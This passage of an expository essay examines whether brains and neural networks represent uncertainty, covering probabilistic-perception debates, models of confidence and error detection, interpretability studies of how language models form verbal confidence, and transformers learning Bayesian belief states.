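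*Is perception probabilistic?* (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021) presents both sides of the question. Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison, who believe that perception is probabilistic, require that a distribution over states of the world can be expressed as a function of neural activity, and that this information is available to later areas of the brain. They point out that in studies like van Bergen's, the width of the distribution predicted people's and monkeys' decisions even though the best estimate didn't change with it. Obvious proxies for uncertainty, such as the picture's contrast, couldn't explain the results. A rule of thumb based on contrast would also fail whenever uncertainty changed for some other reason, such as the picture staying on the screen for longer.

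In reply, Rahnev and Block distinguish two claims. *Weak* probabilistic perception requires only that an experimenter can define a distribution for a particular task, and that the organism's behaviour depends on more than one summary of it, such as its mean and variance. *Strong* probabilistic perception requires the brain itself to define a probability distribution over everything it can perceive. They argue that all the evidence so far concerns the weak claim, and that this claim is almost trivial.

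Their example is a single-celled organism with two sensors. One detects a molecule given off by food, and the other detects a molecule whose concentration happens to rise when the first sensor is more precise. The organism approaches whenever the sum of the two signals exceeds a threshold. An observer could describe it as approaching food only when it is sure the food is there, and it meets the definition of weak probabilistic perception. But it has no model of the world, and nothing in it obeys the laws of probability.

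The example counts against strong probabilistic perception, but it doesn't support the separable view. If the second sensor failed, the organism could no longer adjust for the first sensor's precision, and its decisions would get worse. So a signal that tracks reliability can be necessary for good decisions without being a probability. The integral view is only that the network uses uncertainty to compute its answers, so it could be true even if Rahnev and Block are right.

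Rahnev and Block also accept that the brain represents uncertainty. They favour a "best guess plus uncertainty" view, in which a percept of a green apple, for example, comes with one value for how uncertain the colour is and another for the object. Unlike the strong view, theirs doesn't have to explain how the brain assigns probabilities over all possible objects when it keeps learning new kinds, such as mobile phones. But it leaves open whether the brain uses those uncertainty values to arrive at "green apple" or attaches them afterwards. Jehee and Denison admit that full distributions might exist only within perceptual circuits, which would pass simple summaries to the rest of the brain.

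### What a posterior is good for

A better argument for representing uncertainty depends on there being more than one task. In *Representations of uncertainty*, Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) grant that the best action is a function of what one observes, so a brain or network could learn this function directly and never compute a posterior. Learning the function directly becomes a problem when the task changes.

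They use the example of looking for a bicycle at a station. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it is on the left and a 40% chance that it is on the right, and finding it on the first try is worth 1 point. The best action is to go left. If a parked car then blocks the way left and taking the detour loses 0.3 points, going left is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and going right is worth 0.4, so the best action is to go right. Had the probability of "left" been 95%, going left would still have been better, by 0.65 to 0.05. A system that had learned only to output "left" in both cases could not tell them apart, but a system with a posterior could keep it and change only the penalty for the detour.

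Koblinger and colleagues give three more reasons to represent a posterior. It makes new evidence easy to combine with old, whereas a system without one would need separate training for each combination of sources. It helps in choosing where to look next, by identifying where a glance is likely to reduce uncertainty most. It also allows learning without feedback. Someone who gives up looking for their bicycle and accepts a lift home never finds out where it was, but can still learn from the search by weighing each possible location by its probability.

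These efficiency arguments give a reason to expect represented uncertainty in systems that do many tasks, but they don't show that any particular system has it. A network trained for one fixed task gains little from representing uncertainty. Koblinger and colleagues conclude that behavioural evidence does not yet show that the brain represents uncertainty throughout perception, beyond the variable that matters for the current decision.

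Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, turn this flexibility into a test. They agree with the sceptics that some probabilistic model fits any behaviour, and they don't think that demanding optimal behaviour solves the problem. Statisticians often work with false assumptions, and their calculations are still probabilistic. Lippl and colleagues instead require a representation to have two properties:

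- *Source invariance*: it encodes uncertainty in the same way whatever the cause. A pedestrian may be unsure of a car's speed because of fog, darkness or a hurried glance.
- *Probabilistic transfer*: it makes new tasks easier to learn than they would be with a non-probabilistic representation.

The boat-tracking program with a fog detector fails the first test, because it would keep its clear-weather gain if the radar grew unreliable with age. Passing both tests would be good evidence that a system represents uncertainty in a reusable form, but it would not show that the system needed this representation for the task it originally learned.

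### Criteria for a neural representation of uncertainty

Some of the disagreement comes from experiments that test different things. Walker, Pohl and colleagues, in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty*, a group that includes both Block and Ma, propose four criteria for judging whether neural activity represents uncertainty:

- *Sensitivity*: the activity changes when uncertainty changes.
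- *Specificity*: it still does so when other features, such as the contrast of a picture, stay fixed.
- *Invariance*: it doesn't change with those other features when uncertainty stays fixed.
- *Functionality*: changes in the activity go with changes in behaviour.

In one experiment on invariance, people sorted objects by shape on some trials and by colour on others. The same brain signal tracked uncertainty about whichever feature mattered on that trial. Van Bergen's study tested functionality by relating uncertainty, calculated from activity in the visual cortex, to the variability of people's reports. Walker and colleagues found that studies that calculate uncertainty from neural activity are strongest on functionality, but they knew of none that had tested invariance.

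The criteria also apply to language models. A probe that predicts a model's errors shows sensitivity, but it would fail on specificity if it had only learned to recognise questions about obscure people. Functionality is close to what it means for a network to use uncertainty. Walker and colleagues accept correlations as evidence for it, but steering is a stronger test. None of the four criteria requires that the answer get worse without the signal.

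It can also be unclear whose posterior an experiment has found. Lange and colleagues, writing about theories of the Bayesian brain, distinguish *Bayesian decoding* from *Bayesian encoding*. In decoding, neural activity r is used as evidence about which states of the world s could have produced it, which gives the distribution p(s | r). In encoding, the brain uses its own model of the world to infer p(s | I) from the sensory input I, and its activity represents that distribution. According to Walker and colleagues, studies of population codes usually calculate p(s | r), while work on sampling codes assumes p(s | I).

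A posterior can be decoded from any noisy signal, including the retina's output, so decoding one from the visual cortex or a layer of a language model is not enough to show that the system has inferred it.

### Confidence from outside the network

Machine-learning engineers have a practical reason to treat confidence as separable, since they often change it without changing the answer. The last layer of a classifier gives every option i a score z_i, called a *logit*, and a formula converts the logits into probabilities:

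p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, normally 1. Suppose a network gives Canberra a logit of 3, Sydney 1 and Melbourne 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. At a temperature of 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. Canberra comes first either way, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change their order.

*Temperature scaling* uses this fact to calibrate a trained network. Engineers choose the single value of T that best fits a set of examples held back from training, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021). Guo and colleagues popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), where they found that newer networks made fewer classification errors but were worse calibrated. Temperature scaling was the simplest remedy they tried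 and often the most effective. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) calls it arguably the most common calibration method and notes that the best temperature is usually above 1 because deep classifiers tend to be overconfident.

This is strong evidence that the *reported* probability can be separated from the top answer, but much weaker evidence about how the network reached that answer, because the temperature acts on logits the network has already computed. Temperature scaling also gets most of its information from the network. It applies the same T to every question, so the adjusted confidence can differ between easy and hard questions only if the logits already do.

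Engineers can estimate uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained from different random starting points. They give every network the same question and measure how far the answers disagree. If seven out of ten answer "Canberra", the ensemble's confidence is 70%, even if each network produces only a name. This figure comes from comparing the networks' answers, so no single network could have used it to reach its own.

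Training ten large language models would be expensive, so researchers often ask one model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree, a measure called *self-consistency*. This measure supports the separable view less clearly. The model samples each token from probabilities it has computed, so disagreement among its answers partly reflects the spread of those probabilities.

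Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measure how easily an answer changes when they interfere with the network. They use the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each vocabulary token, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token later. At the end of the prompt, they find the token that the lens most often ranks first across the last ten layers. They then push all ten layers towards or away from that token, a little harder each time, until the answer's meaning changes. The size of the smallest push that does this is the answer's *causal robustness margin*, and a small margin means the answer is fragile.

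Komanduri and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five sets of questions. Wrong answers had smaller margins on average in every case. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the average margin was 0.151 for right answers and 0.047 for wrong ones. The margin's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 across models and question sets. Combining the margin with other measures often improved error detection. For Gemma-3-12B on TriviaQA, adding the margin to self-consistency over ten answers raised the AUROC from 0.65 to 0.75. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, however, adding the margin to the highest token probability slightly lowered the AUROC for all three models.

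They also fine-tuned the models on facts about selected people and things. Llama's accuracy on questions about these subjects rose from 11% to 55%, and the average margin of the answers it newly got right rose from 0.040 to 0.072. Its margins fell slightly on questions about subjects left out of the training. Qwen2.5-7B's margins rose almost as much for the left-out subjects as for those in the training, so learning the relevant facts can't fully explain that model's extra stability.

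The separable view needs a signal of likely error that the network may not represent, and fragility is one. A pencil standing on its end is easier to knock over than one lying flat, but neither contains a measurement of its own stability. Komanduri and colleagues had to run a model repeatedly, with pushes of different sizes, to find the margin of a single answer, meaning how large a push it took to change it. A model that answers once, undisturbed, does not make that measurement.

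Defenders of the integral view could still argue that fragility supports it. In a Kalman filter, a less precise estimate moves further when new evidence arrives. If a fragile answer likewise changes more easily in response to contrary evidence in the prompt, uncertainty would be affecting the network's answers without a separate signal to carry it, much as it does through the number of spikes in a population code. Komanduri and colleagues changed the activations directly and did not vary the evidence, so their results do not test this possibility.

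## The view that confidence is a second computation about the answer

People often know they have made a mistake as soon as they make it. A typist who hits the wrong key may reach for the delete key before the letter appears on the screen. This would be hard to explain if the typist's confidence were just the strength of the signal that chose the key, because that signal favoured the wrong key.

Errors like this suggest a position between the integral and separable views. Confidence could come from a distinct evaluation of the answer, using evidence that only partly overlaps with the evidence behind the answer.

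### Three models of confidence

*Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) expresses this position mathematically and compares it with two simpler models. Suppose someone watches a cloud of dots and has to say whether it is moving left or right. The brain receives a noisy sample of evidence, X_act, which averages −1 for leftward motion and +1 for rightward motion, with variance σ². The person answers "right" if the sample is positive and "left" if it is negative.

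In the *first-order model*, confidence comes from that same sample. If both directions are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | X_act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_act/σ²))

Suppose the variance is 1, the dots are moving right, and noise produces a sample of −0.2. The person answers "left" with 60% confidence. In this model, the person cannot detect the error, because any sample that favoured "right" would also have made them answer "right". Confidence in the chosen answer therefore never falls below 50%.

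In the *post-decisional model*, evidence keeps arriving after the choice and adds to the earlier evidence. If a further sample of 1.2 brings the total to 1.0, the probability of "right" rises to 88%, and confidence in the answer "left" drops to 12%.

In the *second-order model*, the choice depends on one sample, X_act, and confidence depends on another, X_conf, which has a correlation of ρ with the first. The confidence computation has no direct access to X_act, but it can use the person's answer and some knowledge of how noisy each sample is. Fleming and Daw point out that this is the same computation as judging whether somebody else got the answer right.

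Suppose that ρ is 0.5, both variances are 1, and X_conf is 1.0. Taken alone, this sample gives "left" a probability of 12%. But the choice of "left" is also evidence, because X_act must have been negative. With X_conf at 1.0, that would happen 50% of the time if the dots were moving left and about 12% of the time if they were moving right. Therefore

confidence in "left" = (0.119 × 0.5) / (0.119 × 0.5 + 0.881 × 0.124) = 0.35

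The person still suspects a mistake, but less strongly than in the post-decisional model, because having chosen "left" counts in its favour.

The correlation ρ between the two samples determines how much the evaluation can add. If ρ is 1 and the samples are equally noisy, they are the same sample and the model reduces to the first-order one. If ρ is low and X_conf is precise, the evaluation detects many errors. Confidence can then separate right answers from wrong ones better than an ideal observer could with only the evidence behind the choice. This would give a ratio above 1 on the measure that Servajean and Servajean applied to language models. Fleming and Daw say they routinely see such ratios in studies of people.

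The 50% floor on first-order confidence applies only when there are two options. If a system gives Canberra 40%, Sydney 35% and Melbourne 25%, those numbers alone imply that its best answer is probably wrong. They can't imply that another answer is better, because the system picks the option with the highest probability.

When a task gets easier, people tend to become more confident in their right answers and less confident in their wrong ones. Fleming and Daw showed by simulation that all three models produce this pattern, so it doesn't help to choose between them, even though it looks like error detection and is often used as evidence.

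*Neural evidence accumulation persists after choice to inform metacognitive judgments* found in recordings of people's brain activity that evidence kept building up after they had committed to a choice, even without further sensory input. This build-up contributed to their judgements of their own accuracy. The finding fits the post-decisional model and the second-order model, which includes the post-decisional model as a special case.

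Only the full second-order model predicts that making a choice itself informs confidence. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which Siedlecka and colleagues asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better when people gave them after answering than just before. In two later experiments, *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* also found that people judged their own accuracy better when they had information about their response. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a response, but only the second of those experiments found this.

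### One signal for choice and confidence

Monkeys provide some of the best evidence for the first-order model. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision*, had two monkeys judge the direction of moving dots and report it by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared at least half a second after the dots disappeared, and looking at it earned a guaranteed drink about 80% as large. The monkeys couldn't know beforehand whether the third target would appear, so they had to decide on a direction every time.

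The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were right more often than on equally difficult trials where it wasn't offered. Their choice must therefore have depended on how sure they were on that trial, and not only on how difficult the display was.

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, where firing rises as evidence builds up for one direction and falls as it builds up for the other. When a monkey later took the sure reward, firing had settled at an intermediate level before the offer appeared. Random variation in firing predicted the monkeys' decisions even when the dots were identical. Kiani and Shadlen concluded that the same accumulated evidence underlies both the choice and the certainty about it, and that the time taken to decide also contributes to certainty.

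But the task didn't require the monkeys to detect their own errors. When the sure reward is worth 80% of the full one, a monkey should take it whenever its confidence is below about 80%. A first-order signal can range from 50% to 100%, so it is enough for this decision.

More recent recordings complicate the idea of a single signal. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, reanalysed data from 54 to 203 neurons at a time in the same brain area. Just before a monkey reports its choice, the average activity of the neurons that favour that choice reaches about the same level on every trial, whether the decision was easy or hard, so the average does little to predict accuracy. But some of the neurons fired more after strong motion, while others fired more after long decisions. A weighted sum of their activity predicted, with an AUROC of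 0.72, whether the choice was correct. The study shows that the same neurons can carry a choice in their average activity and confidence in the differences between them. It doesn't show that the monkeys use this information, because they never reported their confidence.

The trained network in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* learned a simpler arrangement, in which one variable represents both its decision and its confidence, much as Kiani and Shadlen proposed for monkeys.

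Even if the answer and confidence come from the same variable, that doesn't establish the integral view. In the first-order model, the answer depends only on whether X_act is positive or negative, while confidence depends on its size. Halving every sample would lower confidence without changing any answers, as raising the temperature does in a classifier.

### How a language model forms its confidence

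In a language model, the token probabilities are the natural candidate for a first-order signal, since they come from the computation that picks the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether verbal confidence is a readout of those probabilities and when the model computes it. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers.

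The prompt contained a trivia question, the short answer Gemma had given earlier, and a line break. It then asked Gemma to rate the answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating. Each position in a transformer can use only the text up to that point, so the activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating. If they contain a confidence signal, Gemma computes it without any request. Alternatively, Gemma may compute its confidence only at the colon, from the question and answer.

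Kumaran and colleagues first steered Gemma with a vector that contrasted 25 trials it rated "Almost certain" with 25 it rated "No chance". They applied the vector at one position and layer at a time. Adding it at the line break raised Gemma's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered that confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the signal forms at the line break and moves to the colon later. Steering the token just after the line break had no effect.

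Then they tried *patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This left Gemma unable to assess the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring them at the next token recovered none.

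These results don't show whether the line break stores an assessment of the answer or only the answer itself. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues swapped line-break activations between different questions. When a high-confidence trial received activations from a low-confidence one, Gemma's rating fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The reverse swap raised the rating. Both shifts were larger than the disruption caused by swapping activations between two trials with similar confidence.

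Finally, they traced the route by preventing one position from attending to another, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the line break | about 20% | 22 to 28 |
| From the line break to the colon | about 21% | 30 to 36 |
| From the question and answer to the colon | about 10%, the same as a control | none |

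So Gemma collects information from the answer at the line break and copies it to the colon several layers later. It doesn't appear to reassess the question and answer at the colon.

To find out what the signal contains, Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's stated confidence from six summaries of its token probabilities, including the mean, the minimum and the probability of the first token. Together these explained 10% of the variance, and activations at the line break in layer 40 explained a further 38%. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects much more than how probable its words were.

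A model's evaluation of its answer can draw on more information than the token probabilities and still judge correctness no better. Verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average token probability.

The main findings held for a numeric rating scale, for maths and multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another company, though steering had weaker effects there.

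### Before or after the answer

Gemma computes its confidence even when nobody asks for it, which we would not expect if confidence were an afterthought. This makes it more plausible that the network uses the signal, as the integral view requires. However, the prompt told Gemma that it was looking at its own earlier answer, which might have been enough to trigger an evaluation.

On the other hand, the signal forms after the answer, so it can't have helped produce the answer. Kumaran and colleagues also steered, patched and ablated the activations at the token just before the answer, which determine the answer's first word. None of these interventions changed the stated confidence. This favours the separable view, because the activations that determine the answer have little influence on the stated confidence.

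But the integral view is that uncertainty affects answer generation, and that experiment tested only whether answer generation affects confidence. The prompt already contained Gemma's answer, so no intervention could have changed it. Gemma might well use some other form of uncertainty to choose "Canberra" and then compute its stated confidence separately. The results separate *stated* confidence from the answer, but they don't show that Gemma reached the answer without representing uncertainty.

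The line break is also an important relay, but other routes carry some of the information. Patching there recovered about a quarter of the lost confidence, and replacing its activations with an average only partly disrupted the ratings. With the original long prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because the information could travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions in between. Preventing every later token from attending to the last word of the answer changed 50% of ratings. When Kumaran and colleagues let only the line break attend to that word, 20% of ratings changed.

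### Catching and correcting errors

If a model evaluates its answer using partly independent evidence, it should be able to reject an answer it has just given. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested this by showing Gemma its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions. They asked it whether each answer was correct, with "Y" or "N" as the reply, and then had it answer the question again. Gemma replied "Y" to 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

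Token probabilities predicted Gemma's verdicts on its own answers with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding its earlier verbal confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers alone, token probabilities predicted which ones Gemma would reject no better than chance, while verbal confidence reached 0.74. A probe at the line break reached 0.96, even though the instruction to check the answer came after that point.

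Kumaran and colleagues compare this to memory. People can fail to recall a name and still recognise that a suggested name is wrong, because recall and recognition work partly independently. Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system couldn't detect errors, because the signal that selects an answer always favours it. This is slightly too strong, because a first-order system can give its best guess a probability below 50% when there are many options, as with the 40% for Canberra. The stronger evidence is that token probabilities couldn't predict which errors Gemma caught, and that Gemma went on to find better answers.

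Gemma always chose the most probable token when it first answered, so its second answers weren't better merely because it had another random draw. But Gemma was told not to reason in its first answers, which were usually one to three tokens long, while its second answers often included reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from this reasoning and not from an evaluation Gemma had already made.

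The line break also contained a little information about which errors Gemma could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, neither its verbal confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right. The probe predicted this with an AUROC of 0.61, and 0.68 in Qwen. This modest result suggests that the signal includes some information about whether a better answer is available to the model.

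Interventions again showed that Gemma stores the evaluation in more than one place. When Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the answer, Gemma lost almost all its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the line-break signal in layer 30 brought back 74% of that ability, but removing the signal from an otherwise normal run made no difference. Removing the signal at the last word of the answer severely impaired error detection, and in the middle layers removing both signals impaired it more. The line break can therefore support error detection, but it isn't needed while the last word of the answer carries the same information. That word also carries the answer itself, so the effect of removing its signal doesn't show whether error detection depended on the evaluation or the answer.

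### An evaluation of what?

Most of these tests measured how well a signal predicts what the model will do next, such as replying "N", which may differ from how well it predicts whether the answer is true. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured the two separately. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to commit the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without reasoning first, verbal confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than verbal confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.53 to 0.65.

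Kumaran then removed the part of verbal confidence that overlapped with token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was correct only slightly better than chance. Much of the extra 38% of variance at Gemma's line break may therefore reflect a readiness to commit to the answer rather than additional information about whether it is right.

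*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated verbal confidence to a small set of components that push stated confidence upwards whether or not the answer is right. So even if a model does evaluate its answer, other influences can shape the number it gives. The paper leaves open how the rest of the network estimates confidence.

### Models that reason before answering

Gemma's answers to the trivia questions were only a few tokens long, so an evaluation at the end came too late to affect them. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it could evaluate an early step and try another approach if its confidence in that step was low. Because this evaluation would come before the final answer, removing it could make that answer worse. Confidence could then be a second computation and still be part of how the model reasons.

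The signal does seem to be available early enough. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues repeated their experiments on Magistral Small, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. Information about the eventual confidence rating built up during the reasoning and peaked at its last token. Patching and swapping activations at the line break after the answer still changed the rating. Ablating the line break did not, probably because the same information could reach the colon directly from the reasoning. Magistral also rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left little variation to study.

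*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes were generally better calibrated when they used activations from after a solution rather than before it, though the earlier activations still held some of the information.

In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use this signal to decide when to backtrack, but they didn't test the idea. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt it in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A probe on a model's activations predicted whether its reasoning would turn out right with an AUROC of 0.79 from the first step alone, and 0.95 overall. Some of the probe's early success may come from detecting hard problems, though a classifier given only surface features of the text reached 0.59. The model's average confidence rating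 was 4.55 out of 5 for its wrong reasoning, only slightly below the 4.87 for its right reasoning.

Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the signal to fix the errors it revealed, and concluded that the signal was a by-product of the quality of the reasoning and did not control it. Their result shows that a signal can be present throughout a model's reasoning without giving researchers a way to improve that reasoning. The models may still use some other signal to decide when to backtrack.

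## Whether training for a task produces probabilities by itself

Training on text gives a language model the words that came next, but not their correct probabilities. The integral and separable views first differ on what such training produces. If uncertainty is part of how networks work out answers, as the integral view holds, a network that learns an uncertain task should come to represent probabilities without anyone building them in; otherwise, it may find a shortcut that doesn't require them. Nobody knows the correct posterior for ordinary text, so researchers have mostly tested this with small artificial tasks whose posteriors they can calculate.

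### Why log loss rewards true probabilities

Language models learn to predict the next token by minimising *log loss*, also called cross-entropy. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In base 2, the loss is 1 bit if the model gave the token a probability of 50%, and 2 bits if it gave 25%.

Suppose each possible token i comes next with true probability p_i, and the model gives it probability q_i. The average loss is

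−Σ p_i log q_i = −Σ p_i log p_i + Σ p_i log(p_i / q_i)

The first term on the right is the *entropy* of the true distribution, which the model can't change. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the predicted distribution from the true one, which is never negative and is zero only when every q_i equals p_i. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the true probabilities.

Suppose "heads" comes next 70% of the time and "tails" 30%. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits. The average loss is 1 bit at 50% and 1.10 bits at 90%. Training can therefore push the model towards 70%, even though each example contains only "heads" or "tails".

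The right probabilities often depend on something the model can't see, such as which of two biased coins someone is tossing. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, show that the best prediction is then an average of the predictions for each possibility, weighted by the possibilities' posterior probabilities. This result describes the ideal output, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular network can learn to produce it, or would do so by representing a posterior.

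### Keeping track of a hidden state

Many of the experiments use a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. For example, a ticket machine might be either hot or cold. It prints a red ticket 80% of the time when hot and 20% of the time when cold. All other tickets are blue. After each ticket, there is a 10% chance that the machine switches state.

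An observer who sees only the tickets starts with a 0.5 probability that the machine is hot. If the first ticket is red, Bayes' rule raises this to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The machine may then switch, so the probability that it is hot for the next ticket is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and the probability that the next ticket is red is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

The observer's *belief state* is now 0.74 for hot and 0.26 for cold. It contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Counting tickets would not be enough, because their order matters too. The probability of "hot" is 0.43 after a red ticket and then a blue one, but 0.57 after a blue ticket and then a red one.

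Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers trained only to predict the next symbol. Mess3, one of the processes that generated the symbols, has three hidden states. A belief state assigns a probability to each of them. The three probabilities add up to one, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal. A linear probe on the 64 numbers in the network's final residual stream reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and vanished when Shai and colleagues shuffled the belief states among the inputs.

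Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because any network that predicts it well must contain the belief state by the time it gives its output. Its belief states and next-symbol probabilities can each be calculated from the other, as with the ticket machine, where the chance of red is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of "hot".

A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor must store it to get the third right. Shai and colleagues found that the belief states were linearly decodable here too, though only from all the layers together. Distances between the decoded points closely followed distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but followed differences in next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). So the network kept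 distinctions that made no difference to its next prediction. The task doesn't require a linear representation of belief states, though, because Shai and colleagues also cite a hand-built transformer that solves it perfectly without one.

### Are the belief states used?

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their network used the belief states. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted an ordinary linear probe, which decoded beliefs almost perfectly. When they shifted the network's activations along the probe's directions to change its belief, the output barely changed.

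The fault lay with the probe. To predict a belief, an ordinary regression gives each independent direction in the activations a weight of

covariance with the belief / variance of the direction

A direction along which the activations hardly vary can therefore get a very large weight, even if the network ignores it. Emneby and colleagues then used *ridge regression*, which penalises large weights. The new probe decoded beliefs less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.004 instead of 0.0001. But when they shifted activations along its directions to represent a new belief, the network's predictions changed almost exactly as they should under that belief. The prediction error was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe.

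This shows that the more accurate probe can be the worse indicator of what a network uses. The result is weaker evidence about whether the network reasons with its beliefs, because Emneby and colleagues made the change after the last layer, where the only step left is to convert activations into probabilities.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks represented beliefs about the two agents separately. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the prediction moved about 98% of the way to the one Bayes' rule gives for the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network has learned how predictions depend on beliefs. The method did not work for every process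 they tried.

Large language models can also track hidden states in processes they weren't trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. The language models had to infer each process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing a belief state with an unrelated one made predictions much worse, while writing in the correct one left accuracy about the same.

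However, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted the next letter only about as accurately as a simple predictor that uses the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues could usually predict the next letter better from the models' internal layers than the models did. The models therefore contained information about the hidden state that they did not fully use in their predictions.

### Matching Bayes' rule to a fraction of a bit

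Agarwal and colleagues tested outputs more precisely by training transformers with about 2.7 million parameters on tasks that have a known posterior and far too many possible cases to memorise. They call these tasks *Bayesian wind tunnels*.

In one task, every sequence used a new one-to-one mapping between 20 symbols. A transformer saw some of the pairs and had to predict the partner of another symbol. After ten pairs, ten possible partners remain, each equally likely, so the correct probabilities have an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. On average, the entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits.

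In another task, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Each sequence began with a description of the model's probabilities, so the network had to learn a general method of updating beliefs. Its average error in entropy was 0.000075 bits over 20 observations. Two different distributions can have the same entropy, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the distributions directly and found a divergence of less than 0.0002 bits.

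The method still worked on sequences longer than the 20 observations used in training. The error rose to 0.0125 bits for 30 observations and 0.029 bits for 50, with no jump after the twentieth. This suggests that the network had learned a rule it could apply repeatedly rather than a separate solution for each of the 20 positions.

Agarwal and colleagues also removed parts of the networks. In the mapping task, removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold. Removing one attention head (one of several units that make up a layer's attention step) in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other head, while many later heads were partly redundant. They think this head sets up the list of candidates that later layers narrow down. For the hidden Markov task, they trained a version with no attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training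 length, but rose to 0.56 bits for 30 observations and 1.79 for 50. These experiments identify which parts the predictions depend on, but they don't isolate uncertainty from everything else those parts process.

Other kinds of network trained with the same loss did not always succeed. Agarwal and colleagues compared a separate transformer with an LSTM, which reads a sequence step by step into a fixed-size memory; Mamba, a newer design whose memory updates depend more flexibly on the input; and a plain feedforward network that receives the whole sequence at once. The table gives the average error in bits.

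| Network | One-to-one mappings | Hidden Markov models |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| Plain feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 |

Log loss rewards the correct probabilities, but a network may not learn to produce them. The LSTM's failure may not apply to all recurrent networks, since Shai and colleagues cite a study that found belief states in recurrent networks trained on their simpler processes.

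The transformers' success is strong evidence that training can produce correct probabilities, but weaker evidence that uncertainty is part of how networks reason. The answer in these tasks is a probability distribution, so a network can't answer well without producing one. Agarwal and colleagues say their claim is about the function from inputs to outputs. A network could compute that function without representing a posterior distribution at any earlier stage.

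### Departures from Bayes' rule

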